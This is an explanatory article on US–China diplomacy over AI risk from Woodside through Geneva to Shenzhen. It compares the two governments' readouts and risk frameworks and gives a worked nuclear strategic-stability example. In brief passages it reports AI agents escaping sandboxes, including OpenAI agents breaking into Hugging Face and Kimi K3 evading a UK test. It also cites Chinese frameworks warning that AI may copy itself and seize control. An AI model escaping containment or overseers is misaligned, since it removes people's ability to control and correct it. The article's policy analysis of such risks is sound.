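# US–China agreements on AI risk without a shared doctrine

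## What an interest-based agreement is, and how the US–China AI talks began

The United States and China have held official talks on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) since 2024. By late 2026 they had agreed on a few narrow points: that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, that the two governments should have a direct line for AI incidents, and, according to the United States, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. They have not agreed on what makes AI dangerous.

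The first point of agreement concerned nuclear weapons. In Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). An official Chinese summary made the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Six months earlier, in Geneva, the two governments had wanted different things from their talks on AI. According to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), American officials treated the talks as part of a wider effort to build guardrails against military conflict, while Chinese officials used them to press for looser limits on technology exports and to propose joint research. Beijing had also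 declined to sign an American-drafted declaration on military AI that more than 50 other governments support. The two governments therefore published much the same sentence about nuclear weapons even though they disagreed about the danger. It is unclear how far such a statement can be relied on, or whether it could ever become an enforceable rule.

### Agreeing for different reasons

An interest-based agreement is one that each side accepts for its own reasons, without agreeing on why its terms are right or necessary. A shared risk doctrine is a common account of what the danger is, what causes it and what conduct makes it worse.

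Suppose two neighbours share a side gate. One worries about burglars, and the other has a dog that wanders into the road. They agree to keep the gate shut after dark. The arrangement works well because both want the gate shut, both can see whether it is, and neither has to persuade the other of anything. The idea that people can agree on outcomes without agreeing on reasons is familiar in law and politics too. Problems start with the cases the agreement's wording leaves open. The neighbours may disagree about whether "shut" means latched or locked, since a latch stops the dog but not a burglar, or about whether the gate can stay open on nights when the dog is at the kennels. And if the dog dies, its owner no longer has a reason to keep the gate shut.

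If both neighbours had feared burglars and believed that burglars come up the unlit lane behind the houses, they would have had a shared doctrine. They could have used it to work out that the gate needs a lock, and also what to do about matters neither had raised, such as a lamp in the lane or a ladder left on the lawn. They might still have quarrelled over who pays for the lamp. A shared doctrine would also have taken longer to reach, and the gate would have stood open while they argued about how burglars get in.

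American officials of both parties have described their dealings with Beijing in terms of interests. After meeting Xi in November 2023, Biden said that where the two countries' interests coincide "we're going to work together, like we did on fentanyl", according to the White House transcript, *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference* (2023). Three years later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks for the Trump administration, warned an audience in New York that "our interests will not always coincide", as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent also spoke of guarding against "shared risks", but a risk can threaten both countries even if their governments disagree about where it comes from.

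### Strategic stability

In nuclear arms control, the nearest thing to a shared doctrine is strategic stability, though it is questionable how far Washington and Moscow ever really shared it. Strategic stability combines crisis stability, which means that neither side gains by striking first, with arms-race stability, which means that neither side gains by building more weapons.

A small example shows where a first-strike incentive comes from. Two states each have 100 missiles in fixed silos, and a warhead aimed at a silo has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the missile inside. In the first case, each missile carries one warhead. A state that fires all 100 destroys about 80 of its opponent's missiles and has none left, while the opponent has about 20. If it fires 50, it has 50 left against about 60. However many it fires, it ends up with fewer than the state it attacked, so it gains nothing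 by going first.

If each missile carries five warheads, the attacker can aim two at every silo, which takes 200 warheads, or 40 missiles. A given missile survives both with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so about 4 of the 100 remain, carrying 20 warheads. The attacker still has 60 missiles carrying 300 warheads, so whichever side strikes first ends up ahead by 300 warheads to 20.

Twenty warheads could still destroy twenty cities, so a leader who expects peace has every reason not to launch. A crisis is more dangerous, because a leader who believes war is coming anyway no longer compares striking with peace. He compares having 300 warheads with having 20, and he knows his opponent is doing the same. Missile defences increase the danger, since interceptors that could never stop 500 warheads might stop 20. This is one reason the United States and the Soviet Union restricted them in the Anti-Ballistic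 Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972.

The same numbers explain arms races. When missiles carry five warheads, each new one threatens two more of the other side's silos. The other side then has to build about two missiles to stay where it was, and each of those also threatens two silos. A new single-warhead missile threatens one silo at most, which removes much of the reason to race. Missiles that the enemy cannot find reduce both the incentive to strike first and the incentive to race. If each side keeps enough of them on submarines at sea, neither can disarm the other by shooting first, even if it builds more missiles aimed at silos.

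Strategic stability is harder to apply between Washington and Beijing because their arsenals are unequal. Asia Financial cites a 2023 American estimate that China had 500 operational warheads and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030, compared with 1,770 deployed by the United States and 1,710 by Russia. A state with a small force has more to fear from a first strike, and it can present new missiles as insurance that some will survive. Its larger rival may see the same missiles as the start of an arms race, and both would be using the term "strategic stability" correctly.

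Beijing also uses "strategic stability" more broadly, to describe the political relationship as a whole. The White House accepted that usage in a September 2026 fact sheet, which records an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). On 19 November 2026 Xi used the term in both senses. He spoke to President Donald Trump of a China–US relationship of strategic stability, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported. In remarks released before a three-way meeting with Trump and Vladimir Putin that day, he called for "global strategic stability" alongside the prevention of nuclear war and adherence to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026).

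### Readouts, joint statements, commitments and treaties

How firmly an agreement holds depends partly on the kind of text that records it. A readout is one government's published summary of a meeting. The other government does not have to approve it and may publish a different one. A joint statement is a single text whose wording both governments have accepted. A treaty is a written agreement that the parties intend international law to govern, so a party that breaks it violates that law.

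A political commitment is a statement of intent by governments that creates no duty under international law. It can take any format, such as a joint statement or two separate but matching readouts.

The Lima sentence reached the public in readouts. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that it would appear "as an agreement in our readout today", according to the White House transcript, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). When a reporter asked whether he had any assurance that the incoming Trump administration would carry it out, Sullivan said, "No, obviously not." The agreement was a political commitment, so Biden's successors could let it lapse without breaking any law, whereas a treaty in force would have bound them unless they withdrew from it.

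Leaders can make a political commitment quickly and without ratification, which is useful when the technology may look quite different by the time a legislature votes. But after the Geneva talks, China-US Focus described a formal AI treaty as unlikely "anytime soon" and noted that unilateral statements, even parallel ones, would be hard to verify and enforce. Such statements lack a binding limit, meaning a legal duty not to do or possess a specified thing, in terms precise enough for others to identify a breach. In Lima, Sullivan distinguished arms control, which concerns how many weapons a state has and where it deploys them, from nuclear risk reduction, which covers the "whole family of practices" for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. He placed the Lima sentence in the second category. Inspectors would find it much harder to observe who or what makes a decision than to count warheads.

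### The Woodside summit

The AI track began at Filoli, a country estate in Woodside, California, where Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meetings. After the meeting, Biden announced a list of results. AI came third, following renewed cooperation against fentanyl trafficking and the return of direct contact between the two militaries. On AI, he said, "we're going to get our experts together to discuss risk and safety issues".

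The two governments published separate accounts of what they had agreed. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders affirmed "the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve AI safety through government talks. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, refers to AI in four places but never connects it with risk or safety. It describes AI as an "emerging area" of common interest alongside climate change, and as a field for cooperation alongside counternarcotics. It also reports that Biden, too, wished to cooperate on AI, and that the two presidents agreed to strengthen "dialogue and cooperation", including government talks on AI.

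On AI, the only point common to the two readouts is that the governments would talk. The habits of two press offices don't fully explain this, because elsewhere the readouts match almost word for word, for instance on the climate crisis and on countries "finding a way to live alongside each other peacefully". Diplomats had presumably settled those passages in advance.

The two governments also wanted to talk while they were in a dispute over technology. Xi told Biden that American export controls and sanctions seriously hurt China's legitimate interests, and the Chinese ministry's account describes stifling China's technological progress as a move to contain the country. According to the White House, Biden replied, in essence, that the United States would keep preventing the use of advanced American technology against its own security. Beijing could therefore hardly discuss AI without raising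 access to chips, which Washington was not offering to negotiate.

Woodside therefore produced a very thin interest-based agreement, in which each side consented to a meeting for its own purposes. Some on the American side seem to have hoped for more. Biden said the steps he had announced would help "to determine what's useful and what's not useful, what's dangerous and what's acceptable". Applied to AI, that comes close to describing a shared risk doctrine. The White House notice announcing the Geneva talks set a similar aim. Each government would explain to the other how it saw the risks of the most advanced systems and what it was trying to do about them. The notice also attributed concern about those risks to both leaders at Woodside, though the Chinese readout had recorded no such concern. The two sides had not agreed anything about nuclear weapons and AI at Woodside. "We did not have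 this agreement at Woodside," Sullivan said in Lima, when reporters asked whether China's position had moved.

### From Woodside to Shenzhen

White House and State Department technology officials led the American team in Geneva, but the 2026 round was held as part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, as China's commerce ministry announced in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet UDN, reported that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired the round and that the two sides had set the next one for 27 November 2026. The new setting may make it easier to trade concessions on AI for concessions elsewhere. It may also expose the AI talks to tariff disputes, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes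 linger*.

The two governments use different names for these talks. Washington calls them the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for the technology, while Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses "artificial intelligence" throughout.

The main events up to the Shenzhen summit were these:

- 15 November 2023: Biden and Xi meet at Woodside and agree to hold government talks on AI.
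- 14 May 2024: American and Chinese officials hold the first such talks in Geneva and issue no joint statement.
- 16 November 2024: Biden and Xi, in Lima, affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- May 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Beijing, the first of their three meetings that year up to Shenzhen.
- September 2026: Bessent and He Lifeng chair the first AI dialogue within the trade consultations.
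- 23–25 September 2026: Xi visits Washington, and the two governments announce the SI Dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and, by Bessent's account in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, agree that AI must not take major military action autonomously.

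## How Washington and Beijing each describe the risks of AI

American and Chinese officials now both talk about keeping AI under human control, and both worry about terrorists, hackers and AI systems that escape their test environments. They rank these dangers differently, and each government puts much of the blame on the other. Washington's account changed when Trump replaced Biden and again in 2026. Beijing has added to its account with each edition but kept its original claims, including that other countries' export controls are a safety risk.

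### Washington's changing account

At Woodside the Biden White House spoke of "the risks of advanced AI systems" without listing them. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, listed specific risks after he had left office. He began with terrorists and other non-state groups, who could use AI to cripple infrastructure, make new bioweapons, spread disinformation or send out lethal drones. He also warned that as the two militaries use more AI, their commanders have less time to decide, and a system could start or escalate a conflict that nobody wanted. In the longer term, he saw a possible threat from a powerful misaligned system, one that pursues aims its makers did not intend. He noted that arms control had mostly concerned states threatening each other. Much of his list concerns third parties or the technology itself, so the two rivals can discuss it without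 either admitting to being the threat.

Biden's officials also wanted the United States to stay ahead. Sullivan wrote that he had worked hard to keep the American lead, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a policy of restricting China's chip supply to slow it down. The Trump administration still wanted to lead but at first dropped much of the rest of Biden's approach. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming team to continue the AI talks but found its view "far more laissez-faire". In May 2026 Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the newspaper that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a "winner-takes-all race". In that view, the main danger is losing to China, and safety rules that slow American companies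 increase that danger.

By then a single model, Mythos, had begun to change this position. Anthropic, an American AI company, had built Mythos and restricted access to it. People in industry and government regarded it as a cyberweapon that could get into government databases, banks and hospitals. One speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said Washington had realised that it faced existing capabilities rather than "conjecture about future risks". The same speaker argued that capability and vulnerability rise together in both countries, which casts doubt on the hope that a big enough lead will make safety problems go away. Before Trump's visit to Beijing that month, the administration was quietly discussing an emergency AI channel with China.

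Trump's written policy of June 2026 treats AI risk mainly as a cybersecurity problem. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes an executive order that sets up a classified process for designating "covered frontier models" and invites their developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out mandatory licensing. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency lead the work. The order does not directly mention testing, so it is unclear what officials would do with the 30 days beyond deciding that a model is covered. Three days later, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that told the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and ordered an end to contracts with AI companies that repeatedly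 limit how the government uses their products.

The next concern was runaway agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and in July some of OpenAI's agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. The Straits Times reported that by November Bessent expected the two governments to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

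Trump's own position is less clear. In September he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026) took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. In Shenzhen two months later he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" and called the technology "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He then told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as quoted in Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). He did not specify any rules in these remarks, but he may mean that he would accept light ones worked out with Beijing and reject any from an international body.

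### Beijing's growing catalogue

Xi announced China's basic position on AI in October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a conference on China's overseas infrastructure programme. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) asks all countries to "put equal emphasis on development and security". Beijing sent the text to the UN Secretary-General within a week, attached to the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (United Nations, 2023).

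If development counts as much as security, being unable to buy chips or software is a harm, and a safety measure that blocks those purchases fails at one of its two aims. Beijing therefore claims "equal rights to develop and use AI" for every country, whatever its size, strength or social system. It calls for sharing AI on open-source terms and opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. American officials could still accept much of the Initiative. It asks developers to make sure that AI "always remains under human control", governments to work together against misuse by terrorists and criminals, and major powers to be prudent with military AI.

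In September 2024 the standards committee TC260 turned these principles into a list of risks in its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*. TC260 drafts many of China's technical standards for AI under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The framework lists supply disruption among AI's "inherent" risks, alongside software flaws and deliberately planted backdoors. The committee blamed "certain countries" for using "technology barriers and export restrictions" to disrupt the global supply chain. The engineering concern is sensible, since a hospital cannot safely depend on a system whose maker may lose access to chips and software updates. But the committee also accused those countries of acting maliciously. It did not object to export controls in general, and the same document tells companies that supply models abroad to comply with export control requirements,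 presumably China's own. According to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, an article in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews, the 2026 edition still classes supply cut-offs caused by export controls as an inherent risk.

The 2024 framework also covers loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways its operators did not intend and cannot readily stop. TC260 wrote that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to "seize control from humans". It put this last in its list of risks, under ethics, after discrimination and changes to the traditional social order. Its technical remedies for the ethical risks were filters against discrimination and emergency controls for AI in important sectors, and only the emergency controls are relevant to a system that copies itself.

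The revision of September 2025 went further, as its drafters now thought that AI might make sudden "leaps" in intelligence and end up "vying with humanity for control" (quoted in Jiang 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). They added a governing principle on preventing loss of control and an appendix that leaves the final decision to people at critical stages. They also proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer 2025). They also wrote that models learn basic knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from broad training data, and that extremists could extract it with search tools attached to the model. Still, loss of control was one of nearly thirty risks. Sheehan and Singer point out that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding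 AI rules so far, and they don't expect that to change.

In 2026 Chinese regulators began to treat loss of control as a current operational problem. A policy issued in May lists "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, urged particular vigilance over advanced models that escape sandboxes (closed test environments) and attack real systems.

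A third edition of the framework followed on 14 September. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) says it keeps the old sequence, in which officials classify the risks, match them with technical measures and add wider governance. Its main addition is AI agents. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), said that what agents do in virtual space now has tangible real-world effects, and that the framework is a benchmark for regulators and companies but is not mandatory. A day later the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called for safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", as ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reported. At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that AI's development must always stay under human control.

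### Hazard, cause, remedy and forum

The two governments differ first over what the risks are. Washington's list is short and centres on what the most capable models can do, above all in cyberattacks. Beijing's includes nearly everything on the American list and adds threats to political and social order. China's 2024 framework covers "ideological security", "cognitive warfare" (propaganda and interference in other countries' affairs) and "information cocoons" (personalised feeds that show people only what they already like). A chatbot that helped users criticise their government might therefore count as a safety failure in Beijing but would be an ordinary product in Washington. OhmyNews writes that the United States worries about technology escaping human control, while China worries about it escaping the order of state and society.

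Officials on each side blame the other's models for the danger. Bessent said on CNBC that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models, according to Frudd. This is hard to reconcile with the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out. Hugging Face used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to investigate the break-in because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, has warned that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger Chinese infrastructure. The White House also accuses Chinese actors of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one to copy its abilities cheaply. A White House memo claimed that the copiers remove the original's safety protections, though it did not accuse Beijing of endorsing the practice.

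The two governments propose different remedies because they blame different things. Washington sees Chinese models as the threat, and Bessent argued that the best defence is for American labs to stay at the frontier. Beijing blames American restrictions and wants them lifted and the technology shared. Each government therefore sees the other's remedy as part of the problem. Their domestic policies are closer than this suggests. Neither proposes to pause the development of the most capable models, and both want industry to adopt AI quickly. China relies more on duties for developers, state-backed standards and security assessments, whereas the American order of June relies on companies volunteering.

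Chinese officials have also grown more cautious about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. The 2023 Initiative promoted open-source AI without reservation. By 2025, TC260 was warning that open models, which China's own companies promote, would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. In response, it called only for better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another.

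Guo said that China wants governments to decide these matters mainly through the United Nations and that "no single country or enterprise" can find effective solutions alone. The 2025 framework also names APEC, the G20 and the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. In Shanghai that year, China issued a global action plan on AI governance, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries have since signed the agreement to establish it. The United States sent a working-level official to the UN's first global dialogue on AI in July 2026. It put more effort into Pax Silica, its own partnership on chips, AI and minerals, which had 24 signatories by then.

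Beijing has good reason to prefer the UN dialogue to bilateral talks. In the consultations before that dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. The UN's scientific panel estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China about 15 per cent, and all other countries the remaining 10 per cent. Many of the governments that share that 10 per cent will support a demand for equal access. The SI Dialogue lets Washington avoid them by talking to Beijing alone.

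### Does Beijing really discount extreme risk?

In Geneva, Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls. Sullivan thinks they were sincere, and told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese leaders are "not as AGI-pilled" as Americans. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a model that can do any intellectual task a person can. Someone who doubts that AGI is near, and who mainly wants AI in factories and robots, will naturally find losing control of it a bit abstract. The Wire China similarly reported that most of China's influential policy advisers were unconvinced that AGI was imminent, and that top leaders had not made it a national target. AEI, a Washington think tank, cites an observation that most delegates at the 2024 session of China's legislature saw AGI as a distant goal.

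Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at Biden's State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that Beijing is either uninterested in AGI or ignorant of its risks. He thinks China fell behind because it lacked computing power, not because it chose to. Leaders of its top labs have complained openly about the shortage, and Mythos impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". Beijing also has a bargaining motive for saying that it is behind. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing wins concessions this way, and gives China's entry into the World Trade Organization as an example of a deal that Washington came to regret.

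Sullivan's claim is about leaders, while most of Remler's evidence is about engineers. A country's best engineers may be eager to build AGI while its politicians care more about factories. People who doubt AGI can also still fear losing control of AI, since agents far short of AGI have already escaped from tests.

China's domestic documents are probably the best evidence of its views, because its negotiators had less to gain from them. Sheehan and Singer argue that the 2025 framework was written mainly for Chinese regulators and companies. The CAC released it during a national cybersecurity week, not at the UN meetings a week later, and the first edition had already led to new domestic standards. TC260 published that first edition, which included a passage on AI seizing control, only four months after Geneva. So at least some Chinese officials were taking the idea more seriously than the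 delegation indicated, which supports Remler's view. But they listed the risk last and proposed almost no remedy, much as Sullivan would expect. They expanded the passage in 2025, before Mythos and before the talks resumed, when there was little to bargain over. Most likely, Beijing sincerely gave the risk a low priority in 2024 and has raised it since, and its diplomats used the low priority to press for chips while they could.

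How Washington should negotiate depends on whether China's doubts were sincere or tactical. Incidents and test results should change Chinese minds if the doubts were sincere, but only concessions on technology would if they were tactical. Beijing also suspects American motives. Sullivan said that Chinese officials see any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap", and Washington gives them grounds for suspicion when it warns of AI's dangers while withholding chips.

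### Where the accounts overlap

Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" and differ over how to frame and rank them. The overlap is widest on misuse by people acting for neither government. Sullivan and TC260 both list biological weapons and automated cyberattacks. An agreement on such misuse would not require either government to change its position on export controls. It would give Washington a way to press for safeguards on Chinese models that anyone can download, and Beijing could ask for warning about American models able to break into its infrastructure.

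Both governments also have reason to share information about AI agents that escape containment, because an incident could begin in either country. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past a sandbox at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to researchers cited by The Standard. Sheehan and Singer judge that China's system for evaluating the risks of advanced models lags behind the American one, so China would gain testing expertise. The United States would learn something about how Chinese developers test and contain their models. It would also run a risk, because a detailed method for testing a dangerous ability can reveal a good deal about the ability itself.

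Human control is the easiest point of agreement to put into a statement. China's texts have included it since 2023, so Beijing gives up nothing by repeating it, and it lets Xi appear as joint manager of a technology in which his country is behind. In Shenzhen he told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Xinhua account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Washington also appears to give up little, since Bessent insists that keeping a person involved in major military operations has "nothing to do with competition". However, the two governments may have different humans in mind. Sheehan and Singer observe that when the Chinese Communist Party worries about AI escaping human control, it is also worrying about AI escaping the party's control. That difference would matter a great deal for a rule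 about what a model may tell its users, though it hardly matters for one about who may order a missile launch.

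## The Geneva talks of May 2024

American and Chinese officials met in a Geneva hotel on 14 May 2024, six months after the Woodside summit, for their governments' first talks on AI. Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China on Biden's National Security Council (NSC), told ChinaTalk that Chinese officials were unreceptive at first, partly because they were unhappy about American export controls. He thinks they agreed after seeing that other countries expected the two leading AI powers to do something, and that talking carried little downside. Neither reason requires a belief that AI is especially dangerous.

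### What Washington ruled out beforehand

On the Friday before the talks, American officials told reporters to expect very little. They wanted "an exchange of views on the technical risks of AI", with an emphasis on advanced systems. "We're not looking to develop a joint statement," one said, according to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss ‘AI Risk’* (2024). Each side would describe how it handled the risks at home and what role it saw for international bodies. The officials had consulted allies at length and said the allies understood the "limited nature" of the exchange.

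The officials also ruled out technical collaboration and joint work on frontier research, and said that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). So four days before the talks began, Washington had publicly refused the two things Chinese officials wanted from them.

The officials would not say whether the two sides might promise to keep AI away from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024) reported that one official compared the talks with Cold War efforts to avoid nuclear war and said the Americans would raise the Chinese military's growing interest in AI.

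Beijing announced a broader agenda, which it said both sides had agreed on. It covered the technological risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). The last item could cover almost anything, including chips. The White House called the event talks on "risk and safety", while Beijing called it an inter-governmental dialogue on AI.

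### The delegations

Tarun Chhabra, the NSC's senior director for technology and national security, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side. Their Chinese co-chair was Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs. The Japan Times (2024) reported that about nine officials from each country talked for seven hours.

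The Americans came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. China sent officials from six bodies:

- the Ministry of Foreign Affairs
- the Ministry of Science and Technology
- the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy
- the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
- the Communist Party's Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission

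Neither government listed its defence ministry among the participants. The Commerce Department's presence is notable because the department administers the chip controls that Washington had declared closed to negotiation. It also housed the US AI Safety Institute, the government's main centre for testing advanced models, and neither government said which part of the department the officials came from.

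### Two readouts of one meeting

The White House and the Chinese foreign ministry each published a readout the next day. The ministry posted its version on the WeChat account of Yang's department, and Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated it.

| | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Each side's approach to AI safety and risk management | Technological risks, global governance, other concerns, and AI's use in economic and social development |
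| Complaint | "Misuse of AI, including by the PRC" | US restrictions and pressure on China in AI |
| International rules | A "global consensus" that AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy | A global framework and standards, with the UN in the leading role |
| Point of agreement | None recorded | AI brings both opportunities and risks |
| Next step | Keep lines of communication open on AI risk and safety | Carry out what the two presidents agreed at Woodside |

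The White House text reported the American objection to China's use of AI but left out China's complaint about export controls, and the Chinese text did the reverse. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) noted that the White House did not explain what it meant by misuse. Geopolitechs guessed that it meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights, and suspected that the Biden administration was partly addressing American voters. The advance briefing points more towards military uses, because an official said then that China was deploying AI in ways that undermined American and allied security, and that the delegation would "reiterate our concerns".

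The Chinese readout went slightly further on risk than Beijing's account of Woodside, which had not connected AI with risk. This was hardly a concession, because China had already taken part in the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and helped negotiate its declaration.

The two sides differed more sharply on international rules. Geopolitechs noted that the Americans avoided words such as "rules" and "standards" and did not say whether they would accept the UN as the place to write international rules. Keaten and Chan thought a leading role for the UN could sideline the United States.

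Neither government's readout mentions nuclear weapons, but The Japan Times reported that officials on both sides had stressed a shared wish to prevent nightmares such as a computer-triggered nuclear war. This may have been the closest they came to a substantive agreement. The governments may have left it out because diplomats were still working on the wording. Sullivan has written that the nuclear sentence Biden and Xi affirmed in November took more than a year to negotiate. If so, those negotiations were already under way when the officials met in Geneva.

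### What people said afterwards

Four people who attended the talks later gave the Los Angeles Times a harsher account than the readouts did. They said that Chinese officials brushed aside concerns about runaway AI and turned to export controls, and that a large American team had arrived with high hopes. Those hopes are a little hard to reconcile with the previous Friday's briefing, but officials often lower expectations in public while privately hoping for more.

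Sullivan, who was not among the officials either government named, attributed the Chinese reaction to Beijing's habit of seeing a trap in any limit Washington proposes. The suspicion has some logic, since a cap proposed by the leading country tends to preserve its lead. But Washington had announced that it wanted no deliverables in Geneva, so Chinese officials would have had to suspect a limit that nobody had yet proposed and see the talks themselves as a first step towards it.

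Sullivan describes the meeting more favourably in his own essay. He concedes that it produced no significant results but says that both sides "did manage to identify critical areas of risk that required further work", though he doesn't name them. If he is right, the Chinese delegation can't have dismissed everything the Americans raised, and may have been sceptical mainly about loss of control.

Chinese participants do not seem to have published comparable recollections. Yang Tao came closest when he briefed reporters in Beijing that August, though he discussed American technology policy in general and did not describe the Geneva meeting. He complained that the "small yard with high fences", the Biden administration's phrase for strict controls on a narrow set of technologies, had become limitless. He added that national security was now "a basket in which anything can be put", according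 to Xinhua's *Foreign Ministry says important step taken with Sullivan visit* (2024). He was probably not much milder in Geneva.

Chinese state media blamed Washington straight away. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) quoted Li Haidong of the China Foreign Affairs University accusing the United States of weaponising AI to preserve its advantage. Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told the paper that the Americans' remarks before the meeting showed that the hardliners would not change. Such views are expected in a state newspaper, but Lü's comment suggests that a briefing meant to reassure Congress and allies may have annoyed Beijing before the talks began.

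Geopolitechs gave a more candid account. Its writer, a former practitioner of international law, did not attend the talks but had joined several expert discussions on AI governance in the preceding months. He called Geneva a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue" and thought that a calm conversation was a success, given the state of relations. He also reported that some Chinese experts believed their country had overtaken the United States in regulating AI. Chinese companies already had to watermark AI output, check that their training data was legal and evaluate their models for safety. American companies had made voluntary promises, and the coming election might lead to the repeal of Biden's executive order. According to the writer, Chinese officials and companies therefore had little confidence that Washington intended to regulate AI or was able to. Some of what the Americans saw as Chinese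 indifference to safety may have been doubt about whether the United States would do its share.

### Why so little came of it

The seven hours of talks produced no joint statement, which Washington had said it did not want. They also led to no published list of shared risks, no working group and no date for another meeting. The main explanations for these other gaps are that the two sides had different ideas of risk, that they sent the wrong people, and that export controls hindered the talks.

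There is good evidence, from the Geneva delegates and others, that ideas about risk differed. Geopolitechs found the same gap at meetings of experts and think tanks, where nobody was negotiating for a government. The Americans there wanted to know whether China took seriously the danger that AI could help make or control nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Most of the Chinese experts were more concerned about their country's right to develop AI.

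Former officials and analysts disagree about why Beijing worried less about such weapons. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, suggested to ChinaTalk that China does not feel besieged by foreign terrorists the way the United States does, though he called this a "half-baked take". Gewirtz disagreed, arguing that the Chinese Communist Party plans for catastrophe more than any other government he can think of. He said it worried less about AI-made weapons because it made different assumptions about what AI adds to existing methods.

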